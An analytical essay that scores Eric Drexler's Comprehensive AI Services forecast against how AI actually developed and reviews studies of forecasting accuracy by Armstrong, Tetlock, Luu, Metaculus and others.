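Drexler summarised the argument in January 2019 in the slides for a talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019). In his account, AI systems come from research and development, and they perform tasks, or "provide services". Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so AI can gradually automate it. That speeds up the improvement of AI, and eventually there is a service for every task, including creating new services. Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, and wrote that the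 "C" in CAIS "does the work of 'G' in AGI". He presented the model as mostly a description of how AI was developing and partly a recommendation.

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Drexler thought it more useful to ask what people want done and how to do it than to imagine a powerful system and ask how it would behave. In his account, large services would use smaller ones, as companies employ specialists.

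General ability, on this view, belongs to the whole collection. Drexler pictured a map of all possible tasks on which similar tasks lie close together. Each service is a tile that covers part of the map, and a broader service is a bigger tile. He suggested that the system could find the right service by representing requests and services as long lists of numbers and comparing their directions:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

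Here a is the list for the request and b the list for a service. A result near 1 means the two lists point in almost the same direction. Two long lists chosen at random nearly always score close to 0, so a clearly higher score indicates a match. Online shops already used this method to recommend products, and one search program could find the 100 closest matches among more than 10 million lists in milliseconds. If no tile covered a request, a slower service would create one, either by adapting an existing network or doing new research.

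Drexler also separated learning from using what one has learned. People do both at once, but an expert who took a drug that blocked new memories could still solve a difficult problem. Software developers can separate the two completely. A maker of self-driving cars collects data from its whole fleet, trains a new version of the driving software centrally, tests it and sends it to every car. A thousand cars gather experience a thousand times faster than one car, and the maker can spread the cost of training across all of them.

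His argument about AI research started from an assumption that many of his opponents accepted, that AI would eventually be able to automate any human task. AI research consists of human tasks, so AI would be able to automate all of it. But the individual tasks, such as designing chips, writing benchmarks and testing algorithms, don't require a machine that can do everything. Progress could therefore become extremely fast without any system that modifies itself. Yudkowsky had expected the same acceleration to happen inside one AI.

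### A design job split among services

Drexler used engineering design as an example of a job that seems to need a general agent. The designer has to understand people, know a great deal about the world and make plans. Suppose a town wants a footbridge. In Drexler's scheme the work would go roughly like this:

1. One service talks to the council and turns its wishes, sketches and complaints into a description.
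2. Another turns the description into a technical specification, with a budget, a maximum load and safety rules.
3. A third proposes designs. Other services simulate each design and score it against the specification, and the cycle repeats until the scores are good enough.
4. A shared library stores useful parts of the designs for future jobs.
5. The council chooses from the best designs, with help from services that look for risks and unwanted effects.
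6. Separate development services use experience from finished bridges to improve all of the others.

No service in this process has the goal of getting a bridge built. The simulator's only task is to predict whether a design will stand up, and misleading the council would not help with that. Drexler thought a single general agent would have to do all the same work internally, where nobody could inspect it.

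By 2026 one general-purpose model could talk to the council, write the specification, suggest designs and write the code that sends each design to an engineering simulator. The job still divides into the parts Drexler described, but he expected the structure of the AI to match that division much more closely than it did.

### What Drexler wrote and what readers remembered

Many readers took a simpler forecast from Drexler's report. In a 2019 review, Scott Alexander summarised it as saying that future AI might look much like current AI, but better (reprinted in Slate Star Codex Abridged, *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence*). A superintelligent Google Translate would handle puns in hundreds of languages and still be only a translation app. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, remembered the report as predicting that developers would train a new model from scratch for every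 task in the economy, starting with those cheapest to automate. He added that Drexler might not have meant this.

Drexler expected AI services to share components. He suggested using a map of tasks to find trained networks that were nearly right for a new job, then fine-tuning them. He also thought that a translation service might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering. His definitions set no limit on the range of tasks a single service could cover.

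But in several places he doubted that one system could be very broad. He asked what it would "even mean" to train a system end to end for everything from conversation to AI research, and wrote that generality was "a challenge, not a default". He expected diminishing returns from trying to make one system cover all human knowledge. He also found it implausible that a system would learn both witty conversation and skilful driving from rewards alone. He was right about driving, since robotaxi companies still develop software specifically for it. His doubts looked wrong for conversation, translation, programming and law within two years, and plainly wrong within five.

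Drexler's abstract framework, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), is harder to score. If a service can have any size and any design, one language model that provides fifty services fits the definition as well as fifty separate models do. Almost no outcome except a single agent taking over the world would have counted against the framework. The fair way to score Drexler is to check his more specific statements.

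### Predictions that readers asked for in 2019

In 2019 someone on an internet forum asked for the boldest predictions for the next ten years or less that followed from Drexler's report. They wanted events that Drexler's view made fairly likely and the views of Bostrom and Yudkowsky made unlikely, which is the same idea as the surprise rule. The answers are useful because people gave them before they could know what would happen.

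One person guessed that Drexler would put the chance of AI research moving away from deep learning and reinforcement learning within a decade at 15%, while MIRI might put it at 25%. No such move has happened. If none happens by 2029, the outcome will favour Drexler's view by 85 to 75, which is hardly any evidence.

A second answer listed demanding occupations such as lawyer, doctor, engineer and chief executive. It counted a job as automatable once a public AI service either let a specialist do equally good work in under a quarter of the time or let an unskilled person do the job as fast as a specialist used to. The prediction was that more than 75% of the jobs would become automatable within 75% of the time until somebody built a single superhuman AGI. If that AGI arrived in 2035, for example, the deadline would be 2031. The prediction is still open, and even if it came true it would be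 weak evidence for specialised services, because one general-purpose model could meet the conditions for every job on the list.

The third answer was that if research on general-purpose systems stopped producing impressive results and specialised applications became more profitable, investors would soon move their money to laboratories focused on applications. General-purpose research instead kept producing impressive results, and a few companies that train general models attracted enormous investment, which would have surprised someone who expected specialised systems to lead the field.

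None of these answers addressed whether one model might provide most of the services. People discussing the report were more interested in whether powerful services would come well before powerful agents, and one asked how many years "significantly before" meant. Drexler expected services to come first. Language models were useful as question-answering services by late 2022 and as agents by 2025, so the order was right for these early systems, but the gap was short. His forecast concerned superintelligent services and agents, neither of which exists yet.

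### The scorings of 2023

Barnett returned to the report in 2023 and argued that it had missed the most important development, a general model that developers train once and then adapt cheaply to many tasks. In his hypothetical example, training a separate system costs $1 trillion per task, while a general model costs $999 billion to train and another $1 billion to adapt to each task. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but each additional task costs only $1 billion with the general model.

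| Tasks automated | Separate systems | One general model, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

Companies using separate systems would automate the most profitable tasks first and reach the others over decades, while a general model would let them go quickly from automating almost nothing to almost everything. Barnett also concluded that only a few companies could afford to train the best general models, so problems in one of those models could spread to products throughout the economy. He still thought much of Drexler's picture was right, including the idea that there would be millions of AIs rather than one huge system acting as a unit.

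A critic disputed that last point because the millions of running copies of GPT-4 all had the same parameters, the same knowledge and largely the same values. The critic thought Drexler had described an economy of products from many makers that people could combine like software, whereas there were now three big laboratories with three big models. Barnett replied that GPT-4 was the kind of bounded service Drexler had in mind, because it answered questions within a single session and did not coordinate with its other copies to pursue long-term goals.

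The critic was right about where the abilities came from, and Barnett was right about how people used them in 2023. The critic also expected products to become more like agents, and they have. However, the critic said that millions of adapted models owned by different companies would look somewhat like Drexler's forecast, and saw no sign of this among the largest models. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, now hosts more than a million, many of them adapted from a much smaller number of originals. Most are small, though, and the most capable models still come from a few companies.

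Drexler assessed his own forecasts the same year. He thought his abstract model fitted reality quite well, but conceded that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services and that language models had turned out very differently from anything he expected. He also accepted that they weakened one of his main arguments against general agents, that putting so many abilities into one system would be too complicated. General agents now seemed easier to build than he had thought, and he thought somebody would probably build them.

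His defence was that general ability makes specialisation easier. A company can turn a general model into a medical adviser or a programming assistant with some extra training, or just with instructions, and the result is often cheaper and more reliable for that purpose. Medical AI has developed in this way. This is a good defence of the claim that people would use AI for focused tasks, but not of the claim that broad ability would come from combining narrow systems, since the broad system comes first and the narrow ones are made from it.

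### Many components, few models

Drexler also predicted in 2023 that the best general language products would use several models, even for tasks that involved only language. This happened in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and ChatGPT began sending some requests to a fast model and others to one that reasons for longer. In 2026 he claimed that systems made of many components had become dominant.

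Whether Drexler is right depends on what counts as a component. Nearly every agent product includes software for searching, running code and checking permissions, and some divide the work among several agents. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research product in which a lead agent splits a question among subagents that search in parallel. On the company's own test, it scored about 90% higher than a single agent, although such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Dividing the work can evidently improve results, as he expected.

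But the lead agent and the subagents were all Claude models, and each could have done the others' jobs. They differed mainly in their instructions. Drexler's services were supposed to have different training and abilities, which was why he thought people could test them separately and use them to check each other. Copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots. METR's test of Claude Code also suggests that the software around a model can matter less than it seems.

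Drexler also gave an example of specialisation within a single model, a 2017 translation system that used a design called a mixture of experts. One part of the network sends each piece of text to a few of several thousand small subnetworks, which specialised during training although nobody had assigned them subjects. He expected the incentives for such specialisation to grow as tasks became broader. His example was well chosen, since many large language models now use this design, including DeepSeek's. However, the subnetworks are not services, because developers train them together and none of them is useful alone.

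Drexler's most vulnerable claim about the form AI would take was that general agents "offer no compelling value". He meant agents that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals, which no company sells, and he expected people to want agents for bounded tasks. But he also argued that a collection of services could provide any benefit of a general agent, and customers have turned out to value a single agent that can move between a browser, a spreadsheet and a code editor.

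Drexler and Gwern both expected competition to push people out of fast decisions, such as those in financial trading and missile defence. Drexler thought leaders would keep control of slower, strategic decisions, because a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options. Gwern expected people to check the suggestions less and less carefully until their approval meant little. This disagreement remains unsettled because current agents are too unreliable to work unsupervised for long.

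| Claim in Drexler's report | Type | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will train systems centrally and release fixed versions | Method | Held up | Millions of people use copies of the same trained model |
| AI will help to improve AI without any system rewriting itself | Method | Held up so far | Models write training examples and grade answers for later models |
| Broad ability will come from combining narrower systems | Breadth | Failed for language | One model learned many tasks from text |
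| People will use AI for bounded tasks | Form | Partly held up | Most requests are bounded, but the same agent handles many kinds |
| Self-modifying general agents will offer no compelling value | Form | Still open | Nobody has built one to compare |

The cost of running models, which Barnett gave as a reason in 2023, could still make specialised services more common. A company pays once to train a general model, but it pays for computing power every time somebody uses the model. A company that translates a billion sentences a day therefore has a strong reason to use the smallest model that does the job well, unlike a company that needs a difficult legal question answered once.

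## Which ways of reasoning went with accurate forecasts

No single way of reasoning reliably led to accurate forecasts of how broad AI's abilities would become. People who based their forecasts on general methods and growing computing power were good at predicting how AI would develop but poor at predicting when. Those who assumed that AI would stay divided into separate applications were poor at predicting its breadth. These patterns come from only a few dozen forecasts, so this section first looks at research that compared many more forecasters, some of it on other subjects.

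### Dates for human-level AI

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses a database of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Among predicted dates up to 2100, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. More than a third of all the forecasters expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they wrote. Failed predictions followed the same pattern, so a 2012 forecast of "20 years" looked much like earlier forecasts that had failed.

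The predicted dates are spread so widely that most must be wrong, but this doesn't show that experts were as inaccurate as everyone else. Experts' dates could vary as much as other people's and still be closer to the truth, and nobody could check which group was closer until human-level AI arrived.

Armstrong and colleagues had other reasons to distrust the experts. Earlier research had found that experts judge well when they get quick feedback, face similar problems repeatedly and can break a problem into parts. People who forecast human-level AI get almost no feedback. They also separate "grind", progress that comes from steady work, from insight, which nobody can schedule. Their example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved after 155 years.

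The paper's most surprising comparison is between the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, and a 1965 attack on the field by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. The Dartmouth organisers, who included Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, knew the computers of their day well and divided their problem sensibly. But they expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as language and abstraction. Dreyfus, who had no background in AI and compared it to alchemy, predicted that early successes would give way to unexpected difficulties and that computers would struggle with ambiguous language.

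Armstrong and colleagues concluded that by any reasonable measure people should have trusted the Dartmouth group, but that Dreyfus was far more accurate. They faulted him mainly for suggesting that digital computers were near their limit. Forecasts that something is difficult tend to look best when people score them before anyone succeeds, and this fault looks more serious now than it did in 2014 because digital computers have since become good at ambiguous language. Dreyfus was right for decades about how hard the problem was but wrong about whether such machines could solve it.

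Armstrong and colleagues also tested Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009, which they split into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 ratings, of which 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". They could not classify the rest. That is a respectable score for specific claims made ten years ahead. But Kurzweil scored 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147 in reviews that he commissioned. Armstrong and colleagues therefore trusted his model of exponential growth in computing more than his personal judgement.

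### One big theory or many

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of expert forecasting. About 280 experts made some 28,000 predictions, mostly about politics and economics (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*). According to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher.

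The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Collins points out in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the experts did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Neither years of experience nor specialist knowledge of the topic made any difference to the experts' accuracy.

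The forecasters' style of thinking did affect their accuracy. Tetlock called people who applied one big theory to everything "hedgehogs" and people who combined many ideas "foxes". Hedgehogs often called events "certain" or "impossible", and their forecasts were less accurate than random guessing. Foxes said "maybe" more often, and their forecasts were more accurate than random guessing and sometimes beat the rule that predicted more of the same.

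Tetlock's result is an average over thousands of questions, and on any one question a hedgehog with the right theory can beat a fox. Rich Sutton's claim that general methods which use more computation eventually win is a clear example of a hedgehog theory, and it held up. Tetlock's result is still a reason to doubt Sutton's admirers when they apply his claim to every other question.

Most of Tetlock's questions looked no more than five years ahead, so they provide little evidence about forecasts for 2040. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues later scored a set of forecasts that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small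 and that the forecasters had little time to think.

The same paper warns that people misjudge how small risks add up. If an event has probability f each year, and the years are independent, its probability over T years is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

An event with a 1% chance each year has a 63% chance of happening within a century. Forecasters who called general AI "decades away" rarely did this calculation. If they thought it had a 3% chance of arriving each year, they should have given it a 26% chance of arriving within ten years, which "decades away" does not convey.

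### Luu's futurists

In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored their old predictions strictly as written. Many were too vague or too far in the future to score. Of the three futurists with enough clear predictions for a percentage, the business writer Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%.

Luu then added some people he remembered as good forecasters. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right, and the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his completed bets. In their memos from the 1990s, Microsoft's leaders gave no clear dates but foresaw that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system. Luu concluded that accurate forecasters knew their subject deeply and studied their own mistakes. Poor forecasters applied a favourite idea, such as exponential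 growth, to subjects they barely understood, and did badly even when the idea was correct.

Luu chose the second group for its success, so the comparison exaggerates how well deep knowledge works. Microsoft's own chief executive had equally good information, yet he later dismissed the iPhone. Caplan's record also provides little evidence about how to foresee a big change, since he mostly bet against other people's extreme claims.

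Hit rates depend heavily on the scorer. Kurzweil's 7% and 42% come from different lists of predictions, and Armstrong and colleagues scored more leniently, counting weakly true statements and allowing two extra years. Luu objects that only one of their volunteers rated all 172 statements. On his blog, Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky called the record of three science fiction writers "fine", with Isaac Asimov right about half the time and Robert Heinlein closer to 35%. Luu replies that Karnofsky left near misses out of the total instead of counting them as misses. Hit rates are therefore useful mainly for comparing forecasters scored by the same person under the same rules.

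### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a forecasting tournament on AI progress, with prize money. Its 111 questions covered AI benchmark scores, computing hardware, numbers of research papers and economic indicators, and looked between six months and more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers.

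Forecasters gave a probability distribution over the possible answers, and Metaculus combined these into one forecast. The score compares the probability density that this forecast gave the true answer with the density it would have had if every answer in the range were equally likely:

score = log₂(forecast density at the true answer / uniform density)

A forecast scores 0 if it does no better than spreading the probability evenly, and 1 if it gives the true answer twice the probability that an even spread would. Forecasts on the AI questions averaged 0.70, or about 1.6 times the probability from an even spread, compared with 2.17, or about 4.5 times, for all questions of this kind on the site. The comparison is a little unfair because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before the answer was known.

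Overall, the forecasts were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic, but only because forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing hardware and the number of papers. The hardware errors are weak evidence about AI, since the pandemic and cryptocurrency mining had pushed up chip prices, and one question was about supercomputers that mostly do other work. The benchmark error is more informative because it suggests that people who followed AI closely, with money at stake, still expected too little of it.

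Another Metaculus question was about whether one system would do many tasks, which benchmark scores do not show. Alexander describes it as requiring a single AI to pass a college entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games and pass a Turing test. The forecast date began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after GPT-3. It then rose by about 15 years for no clear reason, and fell again in April 2022 when Google announced PaLM, a larger language model built in much the same way. PaLM mainly confirmed that scaling still worked, which GPT-3 had already suggested. These forecasters evidently found it much harder to predict when one system would do many tasks than to estimate next year's test scores.

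### Six patterns of argument

Most of the forecasts about narrow and general AI used one or more of six kinds of argument, and each kind led to both accurate and inaccurate forecasts.

Some forecasters assumed that researchers would keep building AI the way they did at the time. Stanford's 2016 panel expected each application to keep needing its own system, which turned out to be wrong. Eric Drexler's forecast that developers would keep training systems centrally and releasing fixed versions held up. He explained that this practice would last because each additional copy of a system spreads the cost of training it. The panel gave no comparable reason for expecting separate systems, though it did give one for its more accurate forecast about robots.

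Inferring that a hard task requires general intelligence works better for broad work than for narrow work. Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent, but he was wrong because chess needed only one shortcut. Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that replacing a person in a single job would take a general system held up, since a job such as a researcher's would need many shortcuts. However, it is hard to tell beforehand how broad a job such as driving is.

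**Extrapolating computing power and general methods.** Sutton's lesson held up, and so did OpenAI's 2015 prediction about breadth, at least for language. Geoffrey Hinton expected deep learning to surpass radiologists because it could learn from more scans, but his forecast failed. The trend helped forecasters predict which methods would improve but did little to help them predict when those methods would take over jobs.

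Extrapolation also goes wrong when forecasters choose a trend that favours their prediction. Luu notes that in 2001 Kurzweil claimed life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually, and predicted that within a decade it would rise by more than a year annually. The true worldwide figure was about 0.3 years. Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing a trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. The exponential improvement of computers passes this test, because it is hard to imagine a modern technological society without it. Kurzweil's wider law, which also covers biological evolution, fails because a single meteor could have changed its dates by millions of years.

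Forecasts based on economic regularities had mixed results. Gwern reasoned that waiting for people slows tools down, and correctly predicted that they would become agents. Robin Hanson was also right that AI projects would share improvements. But he was wrong that most of the value would lie in specialised tools, and Drexler was wrong that broad ability would come from combining narrower services.

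Economic reasoning can support either prediction. The division of labour favours specialists, while a high fixed cost favours one product that a company can sell to everyone. Hanson and Drexler relied more on the division of labour. The comparison with human specialists was misleading because every new lawyer needs years of training, whereas a developer can copy a trained model almost for free. Long-run growth patterns are an even less reliable basis for forecasts. Hanson used the dates of the agricultural and industrial revolutions to predict the next one, and Armstrong and colleagues criticised his model because both revolutions could easily have come at other times.

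A list of abilities that AI lacks is a forecast only if the writer also claims that current methods will not supply them. Gary Marcus made that claim, as did Brenden Lake and colleagues, and it was wrong. Marcus's complaint that people could not fully trust deep learning's answers still holds, but his forecast that deep learning might be approaching a wall failed.

**Treating tasks as independent.** The 2016 survey gave related tasks separate dates, but several of them became possible at once with ChatGPT. The survey was nearly right about the total number of tasks AI would achieve, but this doesn't support treating tasks as independent, because the expected total is the same whether or not they are. Kevin Kelly's claim that ability is uneven is a better example of where this reasoning succeeded. Tasks have tended to become possible together when a model can learn them from the same text,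 but not when they need other training.

| Way of reasoning | Claim type | Hit | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projecting present organisation | Method and breadth | Drexler on central training | Stanford's 2016 panel on separate applications |
| Inferring generality from a hard task | Breadth | Yudkowsky on replacing a person in one job | Hofstadter on chess |
| Extrapolating computing power and general methods | Method and date | Sutton on general methods | Hinton on radiologists |
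| Applying economic regularities | Form and breadth | Gwern on tools becoming agents | Drexler on breadth from narrow services |
| Listing missing abilities | Method | Marcus on untrustworthy answers | Marcus on a wall |
| Treating tasks as independent | Breadth and date | Kelly on uneven ability | 2016 survey on related tasks |

The table gives one example of a hit and one of a miss for each pattern, so it doesn't show how often each pattern succeeds. The successful forecasters had often identified a cause that would keep operating, such as falling computing costs or the expense of waiting for people. Identifying a real cause was not enough by itself, because Hinton did so too and his forecast was wrong.

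### Right about one claim, wrong about another

Different forecasters seem to have been right about breadth, method, form and date, which suggests that the accurate ones did not simply understand AI better than the rest.

| Forecaster | Breadth | Method | Form | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in 2015 | Held up for language | Held up | None | None |
| Yudkowsky | Held up | Right about Cyc, wrong about computing power | None | Early forecasts failed |
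| Hanson | Failed | Wrong about Cyc, right about computing power | None | Still open |
| Drexler | Failed for language | Held up on central training | Partly held up | None |
| Brooks | Failed for software, held up for robots | Failed | None | Mostly held up for robots |
| Legg | Partly held up | Partly held up | None | Still open |

Only OpenAI was right about both how general AI would become and which methods would make it so, and it avoided giving dates. Rodney Brooks has the best record on dates but did badly at predicting how general AI software would become. Hanson and Yudkowsky have nearly opposite records, partly because scorers compared them with each other, so a point for one usually counted against the other.

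Accuracy on one kind of claim was therefore a poor predictor of accuracy on another, though six rows are too few to rule out a moderate connection. A forecaster's own field of work may have mattered more. Brooks spent his career building robots, and he was much better at forecasting robots than language models. That fits Luu's emphasis on deep knowledge of the subject.

Forecasts about the form AI would take are the hardest to assess because so few people made clear ones. Gwern was right about agents but made no comparable dated forecast of when general AI would arrive, so we can't check whether the same judgement would have worked for timing.

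### Forecasts from 2021 to 2025

More recent forecasts are a useful check on these findings because their questions are clearer and their probabilities are known. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters badly underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition maths problems. By the second year the AI experts had improved, but the superforecasters were still too pessimistic. The experts' improvement fits Armstrong and colleagues' view of how much feedback matters.

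The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a larger tournament from 2022, with 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Four of those 38 concerned AI benchmarks or contests, and the table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

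| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Multiplying the ratios from the four results would favour the specialists by about 65 to one, but that treats the results as independent, just as the 2016 survey treated its tasks. Improvements in the same language models lay behind all four, so they are closer to a single test, which would favour the specialists by only between two and four to one.

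Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. This agrees with Tetlock's earlier finding about simple extrapolation. The result does not show that a trend line would have predicted AI well, because the questions also covered slow-moving subjects, and forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture.

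The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks, so the forecasts that have resolved so far are little help in deciding whose view of the distant future to trust. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters in this tournament exchanged arguments for four months, but neither group changed the other's beliefs about these risks much.

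Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate on benchmarks. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of 421 people recruited by the website AI Digest, most of them early in their careers. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was unusually optimistic about the pace of AI.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
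|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

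The respondents were close on most benchmarks, but expected about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. Epoch AI thinks the error on the Cybench benchmark came partly from respondents who did not continue the existing trend. Many did continue the trend for revenue, expecting it to double or triple, but the forecast was still too low. The starting figure was out of date, but even tripling the corrected figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Extrapolating from past growth therefore helps less when growth is speeding up.

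People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected such machines later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Their accuracy on next year's scores therefore doesn't show which group was right about general AI. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid benchmark progress and still think general AI is far away, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters.

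### Why these patterns may mislead

The old forecasts give much less independent evidence than you would expect from how many there are. Stanford's panel, Hanson, Drexler, Brooks and Kelly all misjudged how general AI would become because they didn't foresee one development, language models that learned many tasks from text. If text prediction had turned out to be much less useful, all five forecasts would look better, so it is probably fairer to count one shared miss than five separate failures of reasoning.

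We can also judge forecasts only against the one history that happened. Tetlock and colleagues tested how much this matters by rescoring their nuclear forecasts as if certain near misses had happened. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Similarly, if nobody had invented the transformer until 2027, AI in 2026 would probably be much narrower, and commentators might now praise Stanford's panel for its realism. The panel's argument would be no better, which shows how much a verdict can depend on events that no forecaster controlled.

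People also remember forecasters who succeeded. Shane Legg's 2009 blog post gets attention partly because he went on to co-found DeepMind, and hundreds of similar posts by unknown people may have disappeared. Luu tried to answer this objection by pointing out that Yegge kept making good predictions after Luu first noticed him, and that they often came true for the reasons Yegge gave. Later predictions like these are better evidence than an old success, but few people who forecast general AI have made enough of them to check. The database that Armstrong and colleagues used reduces the problem by including obscure forecasts, though it also depends on what people had put online.

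The six patterns were defined only after the outcome was known, which is another weakness. If each pattern had four independent forecasts, each with a 50% chance of being right, there would be a 32% chance that at least one pattern had a perfect record by luck (1 − (15/16)⁶ ≈ 0.32). That chance rises when someone can also choose the patterns and decide which forecasts belong to each. Many forecasts fit several patterns. Drexler's work, for example, combines current engineering practice, economics and separate tasks, so moving one of his claims to a different row would change the result.

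A correct forecast can also rest on a bad argument. Dixon predicted in 1998 that software would always have bugs, which has been true so far, but his reason was that programmers would always be rewriting it for new computer chips. Luu points out that these rewrites cause hardly any bugs.

Tetlock found that models beat intuition, as did Armstrong and colleagues, but even careful models do not fully solve this problem. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when it would become affordable to train an AI with as much computing power as the human brain. Her model gave a median date of 2052 for AI that could do everything people can. Alexander reports that two years later she moved her own median to 2040, partly because language models had impressed her. Luu objects that the result depends heavily on how fast computing gets cheaper. The model gave such AI a 34% chance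 with no further improvement after 2025, and an 88% chance with unlimited free computing. This assumption is easier to find and dispute in Cotra's model than in a bare date, but somebody still has to guess how quickly the price will fall.
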